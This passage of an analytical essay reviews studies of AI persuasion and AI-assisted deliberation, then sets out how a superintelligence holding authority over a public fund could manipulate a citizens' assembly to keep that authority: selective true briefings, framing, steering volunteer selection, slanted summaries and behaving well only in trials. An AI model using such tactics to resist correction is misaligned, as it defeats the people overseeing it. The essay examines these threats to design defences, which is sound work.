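Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

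Across the versions tested, conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on the scale. This is not the percentage of people who switched sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive:

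| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (tested on open-source models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

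The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Developers who can't afford the largest models can therefore still build persuasive AI.

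Personal information made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive the AI was, given how often people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each individual. But if the same argument works on nearly everybody, an assembly can't detect the AI's influence by comparing its discussion tables.

The persuasive versions all made more factual claims, but also more false ones. Overall, an automated check rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate,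 compared with 16% in an average conversation.

The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims. This limits what fact-checking can do for an assembly, because an AI that wanted to keep its authority could argue from true facts and leave out those that favoured revoking it.

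### AI against debaters and canvassers

Those experiments compared AI only with a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants typed to an AI or a human persuader without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

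The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 competitors and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

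| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, excluding the canvassers, and none of these estimates exceeded the AI's average effect.

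AI lost its lead when the researchers held its replies to roughly human length and speed. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the AI did exactly as well as the debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can deliver. The number of claims predicts persuasiveness very well across their groups and models. But the limits changed the length, the delay and the number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

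Assemblies already set word limits, as the Irish one did for advocacy groups, and an AI held to the same limits might be no more persuasive than a good human advocate. But the limits would not cover what members read on their phones between weekend meetings.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

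Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. If 60 of an assembly's 100 members favoured revoking the AI's authority and each had one such conversation with an AI arguing against revocation, about 29 of them would change sides at the same rate, leaving at most 31 in favour. This is a rough guide, since some people change their answers without any persuasion and opinions on such an important question might be firmer.

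Another experiment tested whether AI could change people's behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. However, the donations were small and came from a survey payment, and the canvassers had to type to strangers, which probably isn't where their experience helps most. Humans might do better face to face or with people who already know and trust them.

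### How long the persuasion lasts

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the 2026 opinion experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect after four and a half months.

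About 85% of the AI's effect had therefore disappeared. In Dallas, two-thirds of the overall shift in policy opinions had disappeared after ten months. The two figures come from different measures, so the difference between them means little, but they are close enough that fading over a year can't show whether a change of opinion came from one-sided persuasion or careful deliberation.

The fading of the persuasive effect also doesn't protect an assembly if its members vote within days of being persuaded. A second ballot some months later would help, provided that nobody could repeat the conversations in the meantime. These experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, and people in a society that relied on an AI would talk to it every day.

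### DeliberationBench: ordinary chats compared with deliberative polls

In all these experiments the researchers told the AI which side to argue for. People who consult a chatbot about politics usually don't, and its influence might then be harmless or even useful. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed the deliberative poll as a model of legitimate influence and checked whether ordinary conversations with AI move opinion in the same directions as these polls do.

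The researchers chose 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the one in Dallas. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1) and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of participants, chosen at random, discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to treat the models as discussion partners.

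For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far the average rating moved in the chats and in the earlier poll. Suppose a poll had raised support for one proposal by 0.8 points and lowered support for another by 0.5. The two processes agree if the chats also tended to raise support for the first and lower it for the second.

On the whole they did. The association was statistically significant for both the American political questions and the questions about chatbots. People who had talked about travel showed no such association, so answering the questionnaire twice or using a chatbot can't explain it. About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views.

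However, Democrats and Republicans did not move closer together after the chats. The gap between the two parties' average ratings had narrowed by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale in the original polls, but it widened by 0.03 points in the chats, which is indistinguishable from no change. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. In a planned comparison, opinions became slightly more spread out after the chats, whereas deliberation had drawn them together. This increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the group that discussed travel.

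An invented case shows how the average can move in the same way while the gap does not. Suppose the parties are equal in size, and Democrats rate a proposal at 7 and Republicans at 3:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| After a deliberative poll | 7.2 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| After AI conversations | 7.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

Average support rises by 0.8 in both the poll and the chats. In the poll, most of the rise comes from Republicans, who may have heard arguments that were new to them. In the chats, everybody's support rises by the same amount, as it might if the AI had simply presented the proposal favourably.

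Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have been more sycophantic than a person from the other party would be, telling people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. The chats also lasted about ten minutes, while the polls lasted several hours or days, and nobody in a chat had to face an opponent. Either difference could explain the result without sycophancy.

The researchers say that a shift in the same direction does not prove a similar process. An AI might change people's beliefs by different means than a deliberative poll does and still move them in the same direction. They also advise against training models to match the polls. A model trained that way could produce the right shifts on all 65 proposals after learning only which way to push people.

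The benchmark could also miss a bias on revocation, because it measures an association across 65 proposals. An AI could follow the polls on 64 of them, reverse the one about its own authority and still get a good score. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually, especially any that benefit the company behind the model. An AI's influence on questions about its own power should be examined the same way. But that would require a trustworthy deliberative poll on revocation for comparison, and a society that had one would have little need for the benchmark.

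Consulting several AIs would not help much either. The six models did not differ significantly in how they changed opinions, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. If models from six competing developers shift people's opinions in the same direction, their agreement is weak evidence that the shift is justified.

### The Habermas Machine

In a chat, the AI talks to one person. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to help a small group find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

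1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if in an election and shows the group the winner, or several leading drafts to rank.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

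Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine produced its statements in seconds instead of minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers compared versions of the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

The election can favour a compromise that few people rank first. Suppose five people are discussing the AI's authority over the fund, and the system predicts these rankings: two members put ending it now first, phasing it out second and keeping it last; one puts phasing out first, ending now second and keeping last; and two put keeping first, phasing out second and ending now last. Phasing out beats each alternative by three votes to two, although only one member ranks it first.

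If the drafting model never proposes a phase-out, though, ending now beats keeping by three to two and becomes the group's statement. Although the count is fair in both cases, the choice of drafts decides the result. Members can object in their critiques that an option is missing, but only if they think of that option themselves.

It is less clear whether the machine helps people deliberate. The 2024 study shows that it helps them find words they can agree on, which is useful when an assembly has to draft a recommendation. But its developers trained it on people's rankings of statements and on highly rated statements, so it is built to win approval, much as the persuasive chatbots picked the reply most likely to change someone's mind. People may approve of a statement because it resolves their disagreement or because it is vague enough to hide it.

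Two of the findings could also be signs of steering. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Nobody appears to have intended this. It may be a reasonable way to protect minorities, but it would weaken the recommendation of an assembly where 80% wanted to end the AI's authority. In a test with a representative British sample, separate groups also shifted in the same direction on certain topics. Better arguments may have persuaded people in each group, or the AI's statements may have had the same bias every time.

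Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the system, accept that its opacity could undermine trust in its results. They propose building fairness rules into the design, for example by choosing a voting method that gives minorities a set amount of weight, and using tools that inspect the models to check that they follow those rules. The voting method is easy to inspect, but the drafts and predictions that feed into it are not, and they come from the parts of the system that a more capable AI could most easily use for its own ends.

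### Automated moderators

An automated moderator has less influence over the content of a discussion than an automated mediator, because it doesn't write statements for the group. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs video discussions for about ten people without a human moderator. It keeps a queue of speakers, limits each turn to about 45 seconds, prompts people who have been quiet and flags abusive language. It also asks the group to vote on procedural matters, such as whether they have covered the arguments on both sides. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026).

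Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), studied the platform's use in a 2021 national deliberative poll on climate and energy. The 962 participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On the 27 most polarised questions, 22 of the changes were significant compared with a control group of 661. Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more on many issues. Participants rated the platform as highly as others had rated human moderators.

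Large changes of opinion and a narrowing between parties, which researchers had seen in face-to-face polls, can therefore also occur with automated moderation. But as in Dallas, the control group took no part in the discussions, so software that nudged everybody towards climate action could have produced the same figures.

A 2023 Finnish experiment dealt with this problem. The organisers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one, as Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* describes. Opinions moved towards a more liberal drug policy. According to Gelauff and colleagues, the shifts were similar in all three settings, and a later experiment in Nepal mostly confirmed this with a simpler, audio-only version.

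This is the best evidence that an automated moderator need not steer the result. If the software were biased, its groups should have reached different results from those with human moderators. However, the finding applies only to a tightly restricted moderator. The platform's designers chose not to let it summarise, correct false statements or take positions, and it displays only arguments that people have vetted beforehand. The designers are also the source of this summary, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

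Even on this platform, an organiser should watch how the software prompts quiet participants. It can privately suggest one of the vetted arguments that the group has discussed least, which probably improves the balance of the discussion. But the other members don't see the suggestion, so they couldn't tell if the software chose arguments for another reason.

### Tools that add arguments or summarise them

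*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested ArgumentBot, which intervenes more openly by joining a text discussion and asking whether the group has considered a missing argument. In two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, groups of four or five talked for ten minutes with or without the bot. The bot broadened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI.

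A bot that supplied missing arguments could make discussion less lopsided in like-minded groups, whose members mostly know arguments for one side. The researchers wrote ArgumentBot's explanations from arguments they had collected in a survey, so a person could check every explanation it might give. If an AI composed its own list of arguments, it would also determine which ones counted as missing.

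*Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford, describes a system in which an AI writes consensus statements for participants to vote on between rounds of discussion. This could stop a group from repeating the same arguments. But participants also learn repeatedly where the group stands, which deliberative polls try to avoid. A researcher who found more agreement afterwards would still have to show that the discussion caused it, rather than participants' knowledge of how others had voted.

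Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that such tools could make deliberation cheap enough for very large numbers of people. They want AI to support citizens' thinking but remain separate from formal decisions. They say that summarising, grouping opinions and moderating do not require AI to make judgements on people's behalf. This is doubtful for summaries, since summarising ten thousand comments requires deciding what to leave out, and they note that language models tend to underrepresent minority views. They also point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works, so publishing an AI's instructions would not be enough to make it safe.

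Most of this research measures agreement, participation or satisfaction, and a tool can improve all three while steering the group toward a particular view. To measure steering, researchers could give half of a large number of groups a neutral AI moderator and the other half one with secret instructions to favour keeping the AI's authority. If support for revocation finished at 58% in the neutral groups and 46% in the others, the slanted moderator would have lowered it by 12 points. The researchers could then show recordings to trained observers and ask which groups had the slanted moderator. If the observers were right only half the time, human supervision would not have caught the slant.

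### From one person to a group, and from today's AI to a superintelligence

The persuasion experiments paired one person with one AI, with nobody to contradict it. When an assembly member repeats a chatbot's claim about the fund, someone else at the table may know it is wrong or have heard the opposite from another chatbot. Experts and opposing advocates can also answer the claim. These challenges should weaken the AI's persuasive effect.

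Group discussion can also spread an AI's influence. Goyal and colleagues found that what participants heard in their groups changed the opinions even of those who had said nothing. If an AI persuades three members of a 13-person table while they are at home, the other ten may hear its arguments from people they have come to like, without knowing that the arguments came from an AI. The figures for individuals therefore can't be applied directly to an assembly, and it isn't clear whether they would overstate or understate the effect there.

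The participants were also paid volunteers on a survey site, who gave an AI their full attention on issues that many of them had probably thought little about. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will often sit through long political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life. Assembly members are an exception because they have agreed to spend weekends studying the question.

We can infer even less about a superintelligence from results with present models. If the 2025 trend held, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest model available that year would be only about 3 points more persuasive. Persuasion may also have a limit, because people can read only so many claims in ten minutes and some won't change their minds whatever they read. But the trend comes from models that all persuade in much the same way, by supplying a lot of information quickly, so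 we can't use it to predict what a system would do if it found a better method.

The favourable results are riskier to extend to a superintelligence than the findings on persuasion. A superintelligence could presumably persuade people at least as well as present models do, since it could copy them. But the Finnish moderator was shown to be neutral only for that software, under its designers' rules, on a question in which it had no stake. An AI whose authority depended on the outcome could behave impeccably in a trial on drug policy but differently when the assembly considered revoking that authority.

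## How a superintelligence could manipulate an assembly

An AI that wanted to keep its authority could influence any stage of the process, from the public debate before an assembly to the news reports after it, so it would not have to persuade the members in conversation. Governments, campaigners and careless contractors have already distorted most of these stages, so many of the weaknesses are known. It is much less clear how well the usual safeguards would work against a superintelligence.

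### Before the members meet

Members arrive with beliefs they formed outside the assembly. Giovanola (2026) recounts in *AI and Democratic Citizenship* that Romania annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election after evidence emerged of a foreign campaign on TikTok that used fake accounts, bots and paid influencers. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* describes an imaginary campaign that goes further, in which AI-generated mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for a measure in thousands of online forums until everybody seems to support it.

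A superintelligence might not need fake accounts to manipulate an assembly if most people already got their news and advice from it. It could use the "hypernudging" Giovanola describes, in which a system changes what people see instead of arguing with them. Assemblies usually protect members by giving them several weekends of balanced evidence, which can correct a false belief if the organisers know it is false. But after twelve years of hypernudging, the organisers and experts might share the members' mistakes, leaving nobody able to correct them.

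A claim also does more damage if it arrives too late for a reply. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss election fraud with a journalist. Slovakia was in its pre-election silence period, which Giovanola says made a rebuttal impossible.

Information can also arrive late without any deception. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management published a draft report two weeks after the government closed a public consultation on energy. According to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid*, Mr Justice Sullivan held that fairness required giving people a chance to respond to the new material. World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* reports that he called the consultation "seriously flawed" and "misleading".

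An assembly can fix the dates of its meetings and of the fund's accounts, and let members reconvene if something important emerges. But an AI that managed the fund could influence what the accounts contained as well as when people saw them, and fixed dates would give it years to prepare. Choosing the date at random within a set period would make preparation harder without letting either side pick a convenient moment.

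The British government also asked the wrong question in its consultation. Sullivan found that the paper seemed to ask which issues mattered, although the government was going to decide whether to support new nuclear power stations. Even an accurate question can push people towards one answer. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22% preferred it.

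In the same way, "return control of the fund to voters" and "remove the fund's protection" could describe the same act. Organisers can check for such effects by showing each wording to a random half of a separate sample. This check should be fairly robust, because it doesn't depend on anything the AI says. But it would not help if the AI had changed the options themselves. If the public bodies that could run the fund had declined during the AI's twelve years in charge, revocation would be a worse option however neutrally the organisers described it.

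### Choosing the members

Organisers set quotas for traits such as age and education, and usually rely on volunteers to describe themselves truthfully. If the quotas require five farmers and only four real farmers volunteer, a fifth person who claims to be a farmer is certain of a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, found that in four of nine real selections the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat, whichever program made the draw.

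Some programs make the problem worse. Leximin, which raises the lowest chances of selection as far as it can, sometimes lets a well-informed liar go from a small chance to a certain seat. Minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which discourages lying, but it often leaves honest volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises

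(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

If the average chance is 10%, the highest 30% and the lowest 5%, the score is 3 + 2 = 5. Perfect equality would score 2. They also show that, if no type of volunteer is rare, the most that *c* liars among *n* volunteers can add to one liar's chance of selection grows roughly in line with √*c*/*n* under Goldilocks. Under Leximin it grows with *c*/*n*. If 5% of volunteers lie, attracting four times as many volunteers with the same share of liars halves this maximum under Goldilocks but leaves it unchanged under Leximin.

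Organisers of real assemblies told Baharav and Flanigan that some volunteers misreport their characteristics, usually by claiming to belong to a marginalised group when that is hard to verify. So far these volunteers seem to act alone. A superintelligence could coordinate misreporting by many volunteers, or identify people who would serve its aims without lying and encourage only them to apply. Identity checks would not expose the second tactic, because those people would have told the truth.

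The draw is probably the safest step in the process. Organisers can publish an anonymised list of possible panels, usually 1,000, and pick one with a live lottery. Anybody can then work out a volunteer's chance of selection by counting the panels that include them. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. This makes the result as unpredictable as possible, so members are harder to bribe in advance. Their program did this for 78 of 86 real selections, and they show how to carry it out as a physical lottery. Even a superintelligence would struggle to influence a physical lottery held in front of an audience, but the assembly will still be slanted if the pool of volunteers is.

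Fraud can also come from the recruiters. A random check by the staff of Ireland's assembly found the seven improperly recruited members. According to the Citizens' Assembly (2018), their votes made it impossible to determine the majority view on four questions. Random checks are a good safeguard against a lazy recruiter, who doesn't know which records somebody will inspect, but a weaker one against a party that can alter the records.

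Members can leave after the draw, and French and Laver's Dublin study found that withdrawals can change a result. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, racial minorities and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out at higher rates, probably because illness, childcare and transport problems are harder to overcome without money. Assos and colleagues use past dropout rates to choose the substitutes most likely to restore the balance. Their method treats each withdrawal as unrelated to the others, which is reasonable for illness. It would fail if somebody were persuading one side to leave, so organisers would also have to check how the people who left had answered at the start.

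### Briefing papers and witnesses

After losing in court, the British government consulted again on nuclear power in 2007. This time it included deliberative events, which the research firm Opinion Leader held in nine places on the same day. The government had already announced its preliminary view that energy companies should be free to build new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace complained that the materials were misleading, and the Market Research Standards Board, which enforces the industry's code of conduct, investigated how the firm had produced them.

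Environmental groups, the nuclear industry, unions and others had commented on two drafts but never saw the final text. The last round of comments went to the government department, which decided how to respond and proposed the changes. Opinion Leader approved the changes without seeing all the comments. It kept no record of who had changed what, or why, and did not review the finished materials as a whole. The board found several examples of inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced information, which created a "material risk" of leading people towards a particular answer. Opinion Leader rejected the finding and said the industry body was "not competent to assess" the new techniques, according to Daily Research News Online's *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008).

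The board's criticisms suggest three safeguards: a complete record of edits, a final review by people independent of the client, and a check of each claim against its source. The first two would restrain an AI as well as a government department, provided that the AI did not keep the record or advise the reviewers. Checking sources would help less if the AI had produced them.

The main question about witnesses is who picks them. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) ranks five methods, from letting the body that commissioned the event recommend them (the worst) to letting the members identify them (the best). But members who are new to a subject may not know whom to ask, or may pick people who agree with them. Letting them choose from a list is a compromise, although whoever writes the list limits their choice. In *Generative learning*, its criteria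 for this stage, the British public participation charity Involve says it is desirable but not essential for members to choose some of the evidence or witnesses.

Roberts and colleagues studied three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms, with 47 participants in all. Each jury heard two witnesses in favour, two against and one neutral. Such a panel probably stays balanced when an ordinary lobby tries to influence it, but witnesses choose which data to present and can cherry-pick. Even witnesses on opposite sides could leave out the same facts if they had all relied on the AI's analysis of the fund.

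### Moderators, summaries and the public report

Moderators decide who speaks and when to move on, so a biased one can do a lot of harm. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) had 107 political science students discuss the writing and exam requirements for their own course in groups of about five. They randomly assigned some groups a neutral moderator and others a moderator who argued for one of the options. The students, who didn't know they were in an experiment, then held a binding vote.

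In the neutral groups, 17% voted for the less popular writing requirement. Moderators who argued for it raised its support by about 20 percentage points. On the exam, moderators who argued for the unpopular option cut support for the popular one from 94% by about the same amount. These moderators gave their opinions openly, so the experiment doesn't show how much a moderator could achieve by subtler means. It also can't separate the effect of their arguments from the effect of their endorsement.

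Organisers usually train moderators to be neutral and sometimes have observers watch them. They can also assign moderators to tables at random and compare the results. In the São Tomé discussions about oil revenue, differences between moderators explained more than a third of the variation in outcomes, according to Spada and Vreeland. Being able to make this comparison is a good reason to use many human moderators and train them separately, because comparing tables would not reveal an AI's influence if the same AI ran every table or trained every moderator.

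The next risk is that a summary could misstate what the members said. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) criticise giving transcripts to a language model and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners told them this puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. In the assembly on the fund, a summary could turn "end the AI's authority within two years" into "review the AI's authority", and tired members might accept the change.

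Members can guard against this by writing or revising the text themselves and voting on the final wording. This should work better than most safeguards, even against a superintelligence, because members remember what they said at their own tables. They don't know what members at other tables said, so each table needs someone to check how the combined text represents its views.

Once the verdict is out, opponents can discredit it by attacking the process, even over a flaw that did not affect the verdict. The Pro Life Campaign said the recruitment scandal in Ireland put a "question mark" over holding an abortion referendum, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018), although the seven members involved had joined after the abortion votes. A government can also stand by a result that a flaw may have affected, as Britain's did with its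 2007 consultation after the breach finding, according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*.

An AI could use the first kind of flaw if it expected to lose, and play down the second kind if it won. Both sides could agree beforehand which breaches would invalidate which votes. An independent body could also send every household a paper copy of the text the members wrote, though most people would still hear about it from the AI or discuss it with the AI.

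### Saying only true things

Much of this manipulation involves a lie, a hidden edit or a broken rule, which somebody might detect. An AI could avoid all three by telling the truth selectively. Greenpeace claimed on its blog that the organisers of the 2007 events had "buried" a statistic at the back of a mass of information. The statistic was that nuclear power could cut Britain's carbon emissions by only 4%. Messages favourable to nuclear power appeared as plain statements, according to MrWeb. If Greenpeace was right, participants had the figure but could easily have missed it.

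Suppose 100 members are considering whether to revoke the AI's authority over the fund. At the start, 35 favour revocation, 35 oppose it and 30 are undecided. The undecided members care mainly about whether people could manage the fund competently without the AI. The two possible briefings below are each reduced to one fact per side, and all four facts are true in this invented country.

| | For revocation | Against revocation | Final vote |
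|---|---|---|---|
| First briefing | A public board has run a similar pension fund for 20 years without a serious loss | Voters granted the AI its authority after two years of debate | 59 to 41 for revocation |
| Second briefing | One in five of today's voters was too young to vote on the AI's mandate | The last fund that politicians controlled lost a third of its value | 59 to 41 against revocation |

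In the first briefing, the fact about competent management favours revocation, and 24 of the 30 undecided members choose it. In the second, the fact about management favours the AI, and 24 of them choose to keep it. Nobody else changes their mind.

Both briefings are accurate and give the two sides equal space. A panel of reviewers might rate all four facts as equally important, because the facts about the original vote matter to many of the 70 members who have already decided. To detect the manipulation, reviewers would have to know which facts could change the minds of the undecided members, and a superintelligence would probably know that much better than they would.

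If members saw all four facts, the undecided might split evenly. But a real dispute has thousands of relevant facts and members can read only some of them, so somebody still has to choose which ones to include. The AI could also choose the order and timing. It could put the public board's record on page 3 or page 60, or announce the fund's best-ever annual return in the week before the vote. The evidence that order changes verdicts in real mini-publics, such as the evidence about the last speech in the Korean poll, is weak, so leaving facts out is probably the greater danger.

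The usual remedy is to let each side write its own case. Opponents of revocation would have rejected the first briefing because it left out the fund that lost a third of its value. This remedy works if each side knows the relevant facts. But campaigners for revocation might have to look for their best evidence in records that the AI keeps, using search tools that it runs, and they can't object to the omission of a fact they have never seen.

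Organisers could add a challenge period after the vote. Anybody could submit true facts that the briefing had left out, and a new sample of citizens would deliberate using a briefing that included the most important ones. If support for revocation fell from 59% to 45%, the original briefing had probably been slanted, whether or not anybody intended it. The test would still miss any fact that only the AI knew.

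### Why a well-meaning AI has the same problem

Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* retells Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which four supercomputers run the world's economy and have brought peace and prosperity. The machines seem to make mistakes that harm a few people who are plotting against them, but they turn out to be doing this deliberately, because they have concluded that humanity is better off if they stay in charge. An AI like this would manipulate an assembly for what it believed was humanity's benefit.

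But suppose the AI doesn't want to steer anyone, and a member asks it for the two most important facts about the fund. If it can predict the votes in the table, it knows that one honest answer will probably lead to revocation and another will prevent it. Declining to answer also has a predictable effect, because the member will rely on whatever she heard last. A human librarian faces the same choice but can't foresee the result, so her choice isn't aimed at a particular outcome. The AI could promise to ignore its predictions and follow a rule, such as listing the facts that experts cite most often, but it would still know which side each rule favoured when it picked one.

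Chwalisz and colleagues favour tools that don't supply conclusions but support people's own reasoning, for example by translating, finding precedents or asking questions. This is sensible, because such tools influence people less and their influence is easier to inspect, but the order in which they present precedents or questions can still favour one side.

Good procedure would not reveal an AI's influence on the result either. *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology* explains that researchers can't observe deliberation directly, so they generally judge whether it happened by the conditions around the conversation. An AI could satisfy every condition, sincerely want the members to decide for themselves, and still determine the result. The people who set up the assembly would have to decide how the AI should choose what to tell the members, because an AI that made that decision itself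 would still influence the result through it.

### Four defences

The simplest defence is to keep AI out of the assembly, with printed booklets, human moderators and members who leave their phones at the door. This removes its influence from the room and makes secret interference easier to notice. It may also be the only arrangement that people who distrust the AI would accept. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI, which is another reason for caution. But a ban can't remove what members and experts learned from the AI before the assembly. And if the AI understands the fund better than anybody else, members who never ask it questions may misjudge what revocation would do.

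A second possibility is to give each side its own AI adviser. An adviser working for revocation would have a strong reason to find the public board's good record and point out that the briefing had omitted it. This adviser might not need to be as capable as the AI in charge, because checking a claim or finding an omission is often easier than designing a persuasive case, but it would need its own access to the evidence. DeliberationBench showed that AIs from different companies can influence people in much the same way. Both AIs might also prefer that people not get into the habit of revoking an AI's authority. And if one adviser is much more persuasive than the other, members could end up judging the advisers' skill.

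Organisers could also hold several assemblies that have no contact with one another, each with its own staff, witnesses and booklet. If the AI has a 10% chance of corrupting any one assembly, independently of the others, the chance that it corrupts at least two out of three is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3%. But if there is also a 10% chance that it has slanted a source all three rely on, the total risk rises to about 12.5%, and adding more assemblies can't bring it below 10%. Making the assemblies different from one another is therefore more useful than adding more of them. One could use AI advisers and another none, while a third relied on foreign experts and archives from before the mandate. If they disagreed, organisers would not know which was right, but they would know that something other than the members' values was affecting the result.

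Finally, before it grants the AI any authority, a society could fix the rules for how to select members, who writes the briefing, what the ballot says and how large a majority revocation needs. Fixing them early would stop the AI from using its authority to shape the test, and would stop either side from changing the rules once it sees how opinion is moving. The country could also store paper copies of the fund's accounts and of the arguments for the mandate, so that nobody could quietly revise them later. The weakness is that the superintelligence would already exist when people wrote the rules, and they might well ask for its help.

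Someone also has to interpret the rules and fix them. A reader commenting on the blog post *Fung and Lessig: How AI Could Take Over Elections* proposes a separate mini-public, with rotating members, whose only job is to improve the procedures that other mini-publics use. That would keep the task away from the AI and the government of the day, but the new body would also have to be protected from manipulation.

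### Whether other tests would be safer

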